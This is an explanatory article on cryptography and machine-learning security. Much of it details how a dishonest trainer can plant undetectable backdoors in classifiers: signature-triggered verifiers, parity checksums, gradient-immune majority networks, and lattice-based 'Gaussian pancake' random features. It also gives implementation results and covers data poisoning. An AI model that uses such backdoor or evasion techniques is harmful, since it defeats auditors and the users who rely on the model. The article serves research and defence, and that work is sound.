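# Cryptography as a tool for exposing and reducing security risks in machine learning

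## How cryptography secures the internet, and why machine learning needs something similar

Cryptography is the study of how people can communicate and compute safely when some of those involved may be dishonest. Machine learning is a way of making computer programs, called models, by fitting them to examples instead of writing their rules by hand. Many organisations now rely on models that another company trained, runs or supplied, and have few ways to check them. Since 2022, cryptographers have been proving how badly such trust can go wrong and looking for ways to reduce the need for it.

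*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that pays an outside firm, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a few labels. Here the input is a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and the label is "approve" or "refuse". The bank can easily estimate average accuracy by running the classifier on past applications it has held back and counting the mistakes. But this check reveals almost nothing about how the classifier treats very rare inputs. If it misbehaves on one application in a billion, a test on 10,000 random applications will miss the fault about 99.999 per cent of the time. A dishonest firm can choose which applications trigger the fault, then sell customers advice on how to fill in the form to trigger it.

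The paper goes on to prove that the firm can hide such a mechanism, called a backdoor, so well that no efficient test will find it. Or Zamir, one of the paper's four authors, described his next step in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022). His group had combined cryptography and machine learning to show that the risk was real, and he said "now we're also trying to combine them to mitigate that risk". He pointed to the way cryptography secures the internet as a precedent. He had two approaches in mind. A client might clean a model without first checking whether anything was wrong with it, much as people used antibacterial gel during the coronavirus pandemic. Or the firm might include with the model a proof that it had done nothing suspicious. By spring 2026 the subject had grown enough for two of Zamir's co-authors, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod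 Vaikuntanathan, to teach a full course on it, MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026).

### One HTTPS connection, step by step

A customer's browser uses most of the basic tools whenever it opens the bank's website. The "s" in HTTPS stands for "secure", and the security comes from a protocol called Transport Layer Security, or TLS. The current standard, Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, assumes that an attacker completely controls the network between the browser and the bank's server, and can read, change, delay or invent any message.

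The connection begins with key agreement, which lets two strangers establish a shared secret even if someone is eavesdropping. In the classic method, named after Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, both sides know a prime number p and another number g. The browser picks a secret a and sends the remainder of gᵃ after division by p. The server picks a secret b and sends the remainder of gᵇ. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder again, so both end up with the remainder of gᵃᵇ. For example, if p = 29 and g = 2, a browser with secret 5 sends 3, a server with secret 12 sends 7, and both compute 16. The eavesdropper sees 29, 2, 3 and 7. With numbers this small, anyone can find the secrets by trying all the exponents, but for well-chosen primes of several hundred digits, no published method would finish in a reasonable time on an ordinary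 computer.

Public-key encryption can do the same job. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, and only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Older versions of TLS let the browser encrypt a secret under the server's long-term public key, so a thief who later stole the private key could read every recorded conversation. Rescorla's standard removes that option and uses fresh keys instead. Newer forms of key agreement use public-key encryption again, but with a key pair generated for that exchange; IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of browser connections to the network company Cloudflare already used encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

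Both sides derive their keys from the shared secret, instead of using it directly as a key, by feeding it into a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. This gives them separate keys for each direction of traffic and for other purposes, so an attacker who learns the key for one direction gets no help in reading the other.

At this point the browser shares a secret with whoever answered, which could be the bank or an attacker who controls the network. So the server sends a certificate, a document that ties the bank's web address to a public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls an address, has digitally signed the certificate. A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can check with the corresponding public key. The browser comes with a list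 of trusted authorities and their keys, and it rejects an impostor's home-made certificate because no authority on the list has signed it. This protection depends on the list, which browser makers control and revise. For example, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting authorities whose keys use one particular elliptic curve.

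A certificate is public, so an impostor can copy the bank's real one. The server therefore has to sign the conversation with the private key that matches the certificate. It first puts the messages through a hash function, which condenses an input of any length into a short string of fixed length and makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same result. The server then signs the hash. Because the conversation includes fresh random values and both halves of the key agreement, an attacker cannot reuse a signature recorded from an earlier conversation. The signed text also contains a fixed label that states its purpose, which stops an attacker from passing off a signature made in some other context.

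Next, each side sends a message authentication code, or MAC, over the whole exchange. A MAC is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key that both parties hold. Without the key, nobody can produce the right tag for a new message. Unlike a signature, a MAC convinces only the other key holder, because either of the two could have made it. Here it lets each side detect changes to the earlier messages. If the attacker had removed the strongest algorithms from the browser's opening list to push both sides towards a weak one, the two sides would have hashed different lists, the tags would not match, and the connection would end.

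The browser sends the customer's request only after this. TLS cuts the traffic into records of at most 16,384 bytes and protects each with authenticated encryption, which hides the content and adds a check equivalent to a MAC. If an attacker changes a single bit, decryption fails and the receiver closes the connection. Both sides also count the records and mix the count into the encryption, so decryption also fails if a record is repeated, missing or out of order. An observer can still see the length and timing of the traffic, and Rescorla warns that these sometimes reveal which film a person is watching on a site with a fixed catalogue.

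All these steps protect the channel between two parties, but they don't restrict what either party sends or what it does with the data it receives. Snoogle could send the bank a rigged classifier over a secure HTTPS connection. The bank would know that the file came from Snoogle and that nobody had altered it on the way, but the classifier would still approve loans on demand. Outsourced machine learning therefore needs tools that protect against a dishonest partner, which web browsing rarely requires. Cryptographers have such tools, including zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

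### How cryptographers establish that something is secure

In a 2025 lecture at the University of Oxford, Goldwasser described how cryptographers work. They first define the task and model the adversary, including what it can see, what it can change and what it wants. Next, they define mathematically what a secure solution would be. They then build a solution and prove that it meets the definition under fully stated assumptions. Goldwasser emphasizes the proof because, without one, someone may have secretly broken a scheme that looks unbroken.

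This recipe assumes a worst-case adversary, which can use any strategy, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and is limited only by time. Cryptographers call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, where n is the size of the problem, such as the length of a key in bits. Trying every key is not efficient because each added bit doubles the work. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

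Security for digital signatures is defined by a contest. The attacker receives the public key and can request signatures on any messages it chooses. It wins if it then produces a message and a valid signature that the signer never issued together. A scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible probability of winning, meaning one that falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. Attackers have similar power over what a web server signs, because every conversation it signs includes a value chosen by the visitor's browser.

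Many other definitions rest on computational indistinguishability, which also has a game behind it. There are two sources of data, P and Q. A referee tosses a coin, draws a sample from one of them and shows it to a player, who has to guess which source it came from. If A is the player's algorithm, with output 1 standing for the guess "P", its advantage is

|Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from P] − Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from Q]|.

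Suppose P produces 128 random bits, while Q produces 127 random bits and sets the last one so that the number of ones is even. Any 127 of the bits are perfectly random under both sources, so a player who looks only at those learns nothing about which source produced them. The sources are easy to tell apart with the right test, which is to count the ones in the whole string and answer "P" whenever the count is odd. The count is odd half the time with P and never with Q, so this test has an advantage of ½.

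P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient player has a negligible advantage, whatever test it uses. For example, a pseudorandom generator might stretch a random 128-bit seed into 256 bits that pass for random. It can output at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a player with unlimited time could list all its outputs and win almost every round. A good generator only needs to protect against efficient players.

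Pseudorandom functions have a similar definition. The player queries a box on inputs of its choice and must guess whether the box computes the keyed function or a function picked at random. A simple MAC shows how a proof by reduction works. The tag on a message m is F(k, m), where k is the shared key and F is a pseudorandom function with L-bit outputs. Suppose an efficient forger can request tags on some messages and then, with probability ε, produce the right tag on a new one. A player can use this forger to distinguish the two kinds of box. It passes the forger's requests to the box and returns the answers. When the forger outputs a new message and tag, the player queries the box on that message and answers "keyed function" if the tag matches. The tag matches with probability ε if the box computes F, but with probability at most 2⁻ᴸ if the function is random, because its value on a new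 message is a fresh random string. The player's advantage is therefore at least ε − 2⁻ᴸ. Since F is pseudorandom, no efficient player has more than a negligible advantage, so with long enough tags ε must be negligible too.

Such arguments form chains. In *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, the slides of their first MIT lecture, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) start from one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Raising g to a secret power modulo p is thought to be one. If any one-way function exists, it can be used to build pseudorandom generators, which can be used to build pseudorandom functions, which give secure encryption, MACs and watermarking schemes. One-way functions also give secure digital signatures. Each chain rests on a hardness assumption, the unproved belief that no efficient algorithm solves a particular problem. Such beliefs sometimes need revising.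 In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though these posed no immediate threat to the public.

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan call this a win-win: either the scheme is secure, or an attack on it yields an algorithm for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve. In the second case, though, the scheme's users are left unprotected. The recipe can also end in a proof that no solution meets the definition under the stated assumptions. Researchers then have to accept a weaker definition, assume a weaker adversary, or find a different kind of assumption. The 2022 backdoor paper was largely a negative result of this kind, and the defences that followed it make similar concessions.

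### What a model is made of

The simplest building block of a neural network, a perceptron, multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. A network feeds the outputs of many perceptrons into further layers, and with enough of them it can carry out any computation that a logic circuit can. Modern networks use smoother units, but the weights and the layout of the layers still determine what the model does, so anyone with a copy of both has the model.

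Training sets a model's weights, usually starting from random values (random initialisation). The program runs the model on labelled examples, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce it, repeating this many thousands of times. Two honest runs on the same data generally end with different weights if they start from different random values. The bank therefore has no single correct model to compare with Snoogle's, and a firm that trains in private can also choose the random values.

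Querying a model means giving it an input and reading its output. A customer who uses a model over the internet can usually only query it, which is called black-box access. Someone who has the model file and can read the weights has white-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues apply the distinguishing game to classifiers instead of strings of bits. The player has to tell an honestly trained classifier from a tampered one, and how hard this is depends a good deal on which kind of access the player has.

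### Who might be dishonest

Researchers generally developed machine learning without an opponent in mind. Vaikuntanathan, in *Cryptography and AI*, describes cryptography as theory-first, adversarial and maximalist, and machine learning as empirical, optimistic and pragmatic. Goldwasser recalled in the Oxford lecture that people in machine learning used to find adversarial thinking out of place. She answered that AI systems have become very attractive targets, and that a guarantee that holds against the worst adversary also holds against weaker ones. That is true, but such guarantees require more resources and are sometimes unattainable, so it matters a great deal which party a defence is meant to stop.

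The trainer has the most opportunity to misbehave because it controls the algorithm and the random values, and often the data too. It can plant a backdoor, or save money by training less than it promised. If the training data includes medical records, the trainer can also read them, and preventing this requires a quite different defense from preventing backdoors.

A host that runs a trained model for others can read their queries, change the answers or secretly substitute a cheaper model. Zamir also warned in 2022 that it is "inherently dangerous" to rely on a server outside one's physical control to evaluate a model.

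Users can be attackers too. Some look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model handle them wrongly. The changes are usually too small to matter to a person. Others write prompts that make a chatbot break its safety rules. Users can also harm the company that trained a model by sending enough queries to reconstruct it if the company wanted to keep it private.

A data supplier can do harm without touching the model, by tampering with the examples or labels that someone else will use to train it. This is data poisoning, and an honest trainer may pass its effects on to an honest host. Finally, a distributor of model files can swap one file for another. Such a distributor is machine learning's closest equivalent to the attacker in Rescorla's standard, who sits between two honest parties, and a digital signature on the file defends against the swap in much the same way.

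One company often fills several of these roles. A firm that trains a model may also host it and supply much of the data. This matters for defences that depend on keeping the parties separate. In Goldwasser's scheme for private training, for example, several institutions each hold a share of a decryption key, so none of them can read the patients' records alone. The scheme works only if they do not all collude.

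## Planting a backdoor in any model with a digital signature

Snoogle, the firm that trains the bank's loan classifier, is well placed to cheat because it controls everything that happens before the bank receives the model. To prove that the bank cannot catch Snoogle, Goldwasser and colleagues first had to define a backdoor and what it means to detect one.

### Train, Backdoor and Activate

Their definition involves three efficient algorithms. Train is the honest procedure that the bank thinks it is paying for. It draws labelled examples from some source of data and returns a classifier h, which maps each application to +1 ("approve") or −1 ("refuse"). Backdoor is what Snoogle runs instead. It draws examples from the same source and returns a classifier h̃ for the bank, together with a backdoor key that Snoogle keeps. Activate is the service that Snoogle sells. It takes an application x and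 the backdoor key, and returns an altered application x′ such that

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The first condition limits how much the application changes, measured, for example, by the number of altered entries. The second requires the decision to flip. In a variant, Snoogle chooses the outcome, which suits its customers better because they would pay only to turn a refusal into an approval.

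The definition so far allows Backdoor to return a crude classifier, such as one that approves every application for an amount ending in 77. Requiring undetectability rules this out. In the distinguishing game for classifiers, the player must guess whether Train or Backdoor produced the classifier it is examining. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if every efficient player who can only query the classifier has a negligible advantage. It is white-box undetectable if every efficient player has a negligible advantage even when given the classifier's full description, including the weights. White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, because a player with the weights can run the classifier to answer its own queries.

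Both properties are relative to a particular Train. If the bank has specified a small network and receives a huge one, it can tell from the size alone that Train did not produce it. If Train usually returns accurate classifiers, Snoogle's Backdoor must too, because otherwise a player could win the game by measuring accuracy. The inputs that trigger the backdoor must therefore be extremely rare among ordinary applications.

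### A checksum that almost no input satisfies

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a version that uses no cryptography. They take a network N with d input numbers and read each number as a bit, 1 if it is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. They divide the d positions into n groups and pick a random string v of n bits. A group's parity is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. An input passes the checksum if every group's parity matches the corresponding bit of v. The new network N′ runs both N and the checksum. It gives N's answer unless the input passes the checksum, in which case it outputs the bit in one reserved input position.

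Suppose an application has 12 bits in three groups, 0110 1000 0011, and v is 011. The groups' parities are 0, 1 and 0, so the third doesn't match v. Suppose also that the first bit is the reserved one, with 1 meaning "approve". Snoogle changes that bit to 1, then flips another bit in the first group to restore its parity and one bit in the third group to correct its parity. The result, 1010 1000 0010, passes the checksum and gets the loan after three changes. In general, n + 1 changes are always enough.

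For any fixed input, each parity matches v with probability ½, so the input passes by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A tester who makes q queries has at most a q × 2⁻ⁿ chance of hitting the backdoor. Choosing queries cleverly does not help, because every answer before the first hit comes from N and reveals nothing useful about v. With n = 128, a trillion queries would succeed with probability about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. The checksum therefore hides the backdoor from black-box testing without any hardness assumption.

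Its weakness is that v and the groups are part of the network, so anyone who works them out from the weights can use the backdoor too. Customers may not need the weights, because all the altered applications satisfy the same n equations. Someone who collects enough varied examples can solve for those equations with linear algebra and start a rival service.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

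With a digital signature, the key that checks is different from the key that makes, so the classifier can contain one without giving away the other. Snoogle generates a secret signing key and a public verification key, and treats each application as three parts, x = (w, y, σ). Here σ has as many bits as a signature, y is a single bit that names an answer, and w is everything else. The backdoored classifier is then

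h̃(w, y, σ) = the answer named by y, if σ is a valid signature on (w, y),
h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise.

The backdoor key is the signing key. To activate the backdoor, Snoogle leaves w unchanged, sets y to the answer the customer wants, signs the pair and writes the signature into σ. If signatures are n bits long, this again changes at most n + 1 bits. The construction doesn't depend on the training data or the inner workings of h, so it works for any classifier, including one that somebody else trained honestly.

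The input needs room for the signature. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255 stored in eight bits. Flipping a pixel's lowest-order bit changes its brightness by one step, which nobody would notice. A 512-bit signature and the bit y take up 513 of these 784 low-order bits, leaving 271 of them and all 5,488 higher-order bits for w. About half the signature's bits will match the bits they replace, so a typical alteration changes about 256 pixels by one step each.

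A loan form has less room to hide a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine Snoogle adjusting the last digits of the requested amount, but a few digits cannot hold 512 bits. The attack would need a form containing more data that can be changed unnoticed, such as one with a scanned payslip attached.

### Why finding a difference means forging a signature

The proof is a reduction. Suppose the bank hires an auditor with an efficient algorithm A. Given complete descriptions of both h and h̃, A finds an input on which they disagree with probability ε. A forger could use A to attack the signature scheme as follows:

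1. The forger receives a verification key from the signer it wants to impersonate.
2. It runs Train to get h, then adds a check for that verification key to get h̃. This takes only the public key, so A sees exactly what it would see if Snoogle had built the classifier.
3. It runs A and obtains an input (w, y, σ).
4. If h and h̃ disagree on this input, σ must be a valid signature on (w, y), because h̃ copies h in every other case. The forger outputs the message and its signature.

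The forger never asked the signer for a signature, so it wins, with probability ε, the contest that defines signature security. If the scheme is secure, ε must be negligible.

Black-box undetectability follows, because a player who queries one of the two classifiers gets the same answers from either until it submits a valid signature. Its advantage is therefore at most the probability that one of its queries contains a valid signature. A forger could run the player, check each query with the public key and keep any that passed, so this probability is no higher than the forger's chance of success. Because A had the weights, the theorem also shows that an auditor who finds the added check still cannot produce an input that triggers it.

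Accuracy tests fail to detect the backdoor for the same reason. If h and h̃ disagreed noticeably often on randomly drawn past applications, drawing them would be an efficient way to forge signatures. The accuracies of h and h̃ can therefore differ only by a negligible amount. A larger test set, or software that generates unusual applications, doesn't change this as long as the testing takes polynomial time.

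The proof requires only a weak cryptographic assumption. Secure signatures exist if one-way functions do, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) call the existence of one-way functions the minimal cryptographic assumption in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* concludes that such backdoors are possible as long as any kind of cryptography is.

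However, the theorem may not hold for a working network, because its proof treats inputs as strings of bits, while neural networks usually accept any real number. An attacker can therefore submit 0.5 where the designer expected 0 or 1. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) built the standard cipher AES-128 in the natural way from ReLU units, which output their total if it is positive and zero otherwise, and broke it in every trial using such in-between inputs. They also developed a provably secure protection that adds only a constant number of layers, but Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, then described an attack on the protected AES network that uses floating-point numbers, the rounded form in which computers store real numbers. A signature verifier contains no secret key to steal, but an in-between input might make a badly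 built one accept without a signature, and the reduction would then no longer apply. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest reading only the sign of each number, which turns every input back into bits.

### Why customers cannot copy the backdoor

A customer who buys one altered application from Snoogle holds a genuine message and signature, and she might hope to learn from it how to alter other applications. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if such examples do not help her do this. Their formal definition compares two attackers who both have the full description of h̃. One can also send Snoogle as many applications as she likes and receive each back in altered form. Each attacker must produce a pair of nearby inputs that h̃ treats differently, and the altered input in the pair must be new. The definition requires that the examples improve the chance of success by at most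 a negligible amount.

The definition has to compare attackers rather than require that everyone without the key always fail, because h may have adversarial examples of its own that people can find without any backdoor.

If the attacker with the examples produces an altered input that contains a valid signature, she has forged that signature, because Snoogle never issued it with that message. The proof relies on a strong form of signature security, which also rules out making a second valid signature on a message that already has one. Without it, she could replace the signature in an application she had bought with another valid one, and the result would count as new.

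If the other attacker's altered input contains no valid signature, she did not need Snoogle's examples. She could have generated her own key pair, put its verification key into h̃, and signed as many practice examples as she wanted. Any unsigned adversarial example she found this way would also work on the original h̃, because the two versions treat unsigned inputs alike.

Snoogle can therefore charge for every application without creating competitors. How much it can charge depends on h, because if ordinary adversarial examples are easy to find, customers can get their loans without paying Snoogle. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the 2022 paper does not analyse whether an attacker without the key could do as well as one with it.

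Attackers have used the same principle in conventional software. In February 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan inserted a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression package found in most versions of Linux. The backdoor let the holder of one private key run commands on affected servers. *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma* (Patrakov, 2024) relays a preliminary analysis by Filippo Valsorda. According to this analysis, the malicious code verified a signature on the server's host key before running a command, so a signature captured at one server would not work at another. Researchers who analyzed the code could see the verification key but could not use it to create signatures.

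### Surviving further training

The bank might continue training the classifier on its own data, in the hope of disrupting whatever Snoogle left in it. The usual method is gradient descent, which replaces the weights w with

w − η∇ℓ(w).

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of the network's error, and η is a small step size. The gradient ∇ℓ(w) gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. If the gradient is zero, the weights don't change.

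Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any neural network N can be made immune to this procedure. If N has depth d, they construct a network N′ of depth d + 1 that gives the same answer on every input and has a zero gradient for every loss. N′ is larger than N only by a constant factor. If N has a backdoor, N′ has it too, and no number of gradient steps will remove it.

The construction runs three copies of N and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote, adding up the copies' votes and outputting 1 if the total is at least 3/2. Since the copies are identical, their votes total either 0 or 3. Changing one weight inside a copy can affect only that copy's vote, and the other two still outvote it. Small changes to the final unit don't matter either, because any threshold between 0 and 3 gives the same output. No small change to a single weight affects the output, so every entry of the gradient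 is zero.

This works only if each copy outputs exactly 0 or 1, as perceptrons do, and if the loss depends on the weights only through the network's answers. Many training programs add a penalty for large weights, which would still shrink the weights. The theorem doesn't protect against changes to many weights at once, such as added noise, or against retraining from scratch. The immunity might also expose Snoogle, because a bank that trains its classifier for another week and finds that no weight has changed has good reason to be suspicious.

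The signature backdoor persists less conspicuously, and the paper gives an intuitive argument for why. The verifier always rejects ordinary inputs. If its last unit is a threshold or a ReLU, slight changes to its weights leave the output at zero, so the gradient for this part of the network vanishes while the rest can keep learning. Training on triggered inputs might disturb the verifier, but the bank cannot produce such inputs.

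### An implementation with image classifiers

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks: Boon and Bane*, built the signature construction for image classifiers and measured its effect on performance. They also used the mechanism for defence. They placed a verifier beside ResNet-18, a standard image network, and tested it on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 32-by-32-pixel colour images, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of photographs, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels.

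In the attack, the lowest-order bits of certain pixels hold a message that includes the image's true label, along with the message's signature. If the signature is valid, the verifier replaces the network's answer with a different class. Ngo and colleagues tried two signature schemes, Ed25519 and Dilithium2. An Ed25519 signature takes 512 bits, while one from Dilithium2, which is designed to resist quantum computers, takes about 19,000, too many to fit in the lowest-order bits of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values.

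| Accuracy, per cent | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: signature in the wrong place | 92.29 | 80.11 |
| Attack: valid signature | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| Ownership test: without valid signatures | 14.00 | 0.00 |
| Ownership test: with valid signatures | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| User authentication: wrong key | 9.91 | 0.09 |
| User authentication: right key | 92.26 | 80.11 |
| Leak tracking: another user's labels (average) | 10.04 | 0.10 |
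| Leak tracking: the user's own labels | 100.00 | 100.00 |

A misplaced signature had essentially no effect compared with the clean network, which scored 92.26 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 80.11 per cent on ImageNet. Even one wrong pixel stopped the backdoor from working. Adding random noise to a model's inputs is therefore a natural defence, although an attacker who expects the noise can prepare for it. The drop to about 1 per cent is less informative than it looks, because the verifier overrides the network.

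The backdoor is easier to detect from running times. Extracting a Dilithium2 signature from an ImageNet photograph was so slow that the backdoored network took up to 25.8 times as long as the clean one to process an image. The relative delay was smaller for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect that parallel computing would reduce it. Black-box undetectability concerns only a classifier's answers, so timing the classifier might still expose a backdoor that meets the definition. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the XZ backdoor in roughly this way, after noticing that remote logins were using too much processor time.

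For the ownership test, Ngo and colleagues took 100 images of handwritten digits and gave each an arbitrary label derived from a secret key. The model returns these labels only when valid signatures accompany the images, so an auditor who holds the signatures can show whose model it is. In the authentication scheme, the model gives useful answers only to users with the right key and otherwise does no better than guessing. For leak tracking, the researchers simulated 100 users, each with their own copy of the model and their own set of labels. A copy never matched more than 23 per cent of another user's labels on CIFAR-10, or 2 per cent on ImageNet, so a leaked copy can be traced to its source.

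All three defences assume that the adversary can only query the model, as Ngo and colleagues acknowledge. That assumption is hard to justify for the ownership test, where the adversary has stolen the model file and can delete a verifier that sits beside the network. The authentication scheme exposes users' secret signing keys to whoever runs the model, because users submit the keys with their images. A web server, by contrast, proves its identity without revealing its private key. Bogdanov and colleagues offer another way to prove who trained a model, using a backdoor hidden in the weights themselves.

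### What a reader of the weights can see

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a four-layer neural network can verify certain signatures based on lattice problems, so the verifier need not be a separate program. But they do not prove that such a verifier would escape notice, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) write in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that white-box inspection easily finds the verification logic. The bank can then remove that logic and keep h, which works well without it.

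Hiding the verifier from such a reader requires further tools, such as the program obfuscation used in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). An obfuscated program might still look suspicious, as Quanta Magazine notes, but it would give a malicious trainer plausible deniability. Snoogle often would not need these tools, because few customers examine a network's weights by hand, and if Snoogle hosts the classifier, the bank never receives the weights.

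On the internet, signature checks protect users. A browser rejects a server that cannot sign for the bank's address, which works because nobody else can forge that signature. In Snoogle's classifier, the same unforgeability protects Snoogle. The bank cannot use the backdoor in its own model, but any customer who has paid for a signature can.

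## Backdoors that stay hidden when the weights are open to inspection

An auditor who reads the weights could find and delete a separate verifier, so Snoogle needs a backdoor without one. Goldwasser and colleagues construct such a backdoor for training methods that draw random numbers at the start and never change them. Snoogle runs the algorithm the bank asked for on the data the bank specified, and cheats only when it draws the random numbers. It can give the bank those numbers afterwards, along with the weights and the training data. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient test can distinguish Snoogle's numbers from properly drawn ones.

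### Flipping every feature at once

The training method is called random Fourier features, and Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed it in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer. Suppose an application x is a list of d numbers. For each hidden unit, the program draws a list g of d numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a random phase b between 0 and 1. The unit then computes the feature

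φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

Here ⟨g, x⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of g and x and adds up the results. Training keeps g and b fixed and chooses only a weight for each feature. The classifier approves the loan if the weighted sum of the features is positive and refuses it otherwise. Fitting these weights is quick, and with enough features the classifier performs about as well as an established but slower method that classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples.

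Snoogle wants a secret list s for which ⟨g, s⟩ is almost exactly a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −0.5, for every g in the network. Adding s to an application shifts each cosine by a whole number of cycles plus half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, if ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1, the feature is cos(36°), or about 0.81. If ⟨g, s⟩ is 3.5, the altered application gives 3.6, and the feature becomes cos(216°), or about −0.81. Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and a refusal turns into an approval.

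The flip works for almost any weights that training produces, so Snoogle can plant the backdoor before it sees any data, and the bank cannot remove it by refitting the final weights. The flip fails only for applications whose weighted sum is very close to zero, because the inner products are not exactly half-integers. Ordinary methods for finding adversarial examples can handle those cases.

This backdoor is much harder to profit from than the one based on signatures, because the backdoor key is s itself. A customer can recover s by subtracting her original application from the altered one, and can then alter anybody's application. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training method can have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

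### Why finding the secret would solve a lattice problem

If each ⟨g, s⟩ is close to a half-integer, the lists g, seen as points in d-dimensional space, lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to s. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In 100 dimensions, the construction puts neighbouring layers 0.05 apart, so about 80 of them lie within two standard deviations of the centre. Someone who knew the direction of s could project the points onto it and see the gaps. In other directions the layers overlap, and the points look like samples from a normal distribution.

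Even along s, the points have almost the same spread as they would without the layers. This defeats spectral methods, a common way of looking for backdoors, which search for directions with unusual variance. There are enough points to find s by trying all directions, but that would take far too long.

The evidence that no shortcut exists comes from learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret from noisy linear equations. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced a continuous version in 2021. A player receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of d standard normal numbers. In one case, each z is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1. In the other,

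z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e mod 1,

where u is a secret direction, γ is at least 2√d, e is a little normal noise, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The player has to say which case it is in. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient player who could do this would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in any lattice. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the belief that such problems are hard even for quantum computers underlies much of post-quantum cryptography.

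Keeping only the pairs where z is close to ½ produces pancakes in the second case. The remaining y's have γ⟨y, u⟩ close to a half-integer, so γu can serve as s. In the first case, the remaining y's are still ordinary normal samples.

Suppose an auditor can tell tampered classifiers from honest ones. A player given a batch of lists that are either normal samples or pancakes can use them as the hidden layer, draw the phases, train the final weights on the bank's data and show the auditor the resulting classifier. This classifier is exactly what the honest algorithm produces if the lists are normal, and exactly what Snoogle produces if they are pancakes. The player can therefore use the auditor's verdict to determine which kind of list it had. The player doesn't need s, because Snoogle's training doesn't use it.

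To keep the altered application close to the original, Snoogle can make pancakes in a small number of dimensions, assign these to randomly chosen positions in the application, and fill every other position in g with numbers drawn from a normal distribution. With 10,000 positions and a 100-dimensional secret, activating the backdoor changes only 100 entries. But the protection is weaker because the proof then relies on a lattice problem in 100 dimensions instead of 10,000.

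### A second version with ReLU units

Goldwasser and colleagues also plant a backdoor in a network whose features are ReLU(⟨g, x⟩). The network approves an application x if the average feature exceeds a threshold. Snoogle draws the g's from a normal distribution with slightly more variance along one secret direction ν, which has only a few non-zero entries. Adding a multiple of ν to the application makes the values ⟨g, x⟩ more spread out. ReLU turns the negative ones into zeros, so the average rises and can cross the threshold. This backdoor can only turn refusals into approvals, which is all that Snoogle's customers want.

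For an application of length 1, the average feature in an honest network is about 0.40. If the variance along ν is doubled and Snoogle adds 2ν to an application at right angles to ν, the average rises to about 1.20. But adding any vector of length 2 at right angles to the application would raise an honest network's average to 0.89. So much of the effect comes from making the input larger, which requires no secret.

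Detecting the extra variance is a form of sparse principal component analysis. When the number of samples is similar to the number of dimensions, random fluctuations hide the extra variance. Finding it is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true, meaning that no efficient algorithm can detect a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. This guarantee is weaker than those in the earlier proofs. Eggen and colleagues point out that the auditor's advantage shrinks towards zero as the neural network grows, but not fast enough to be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

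### The precedent of Dual_EC_DRBG

Cryptographers had seen a secret hidden in random numbers before. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard that included the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. The generator used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number means adding together that many copies of it, which is easy to compute but believed to be hard to reverse.

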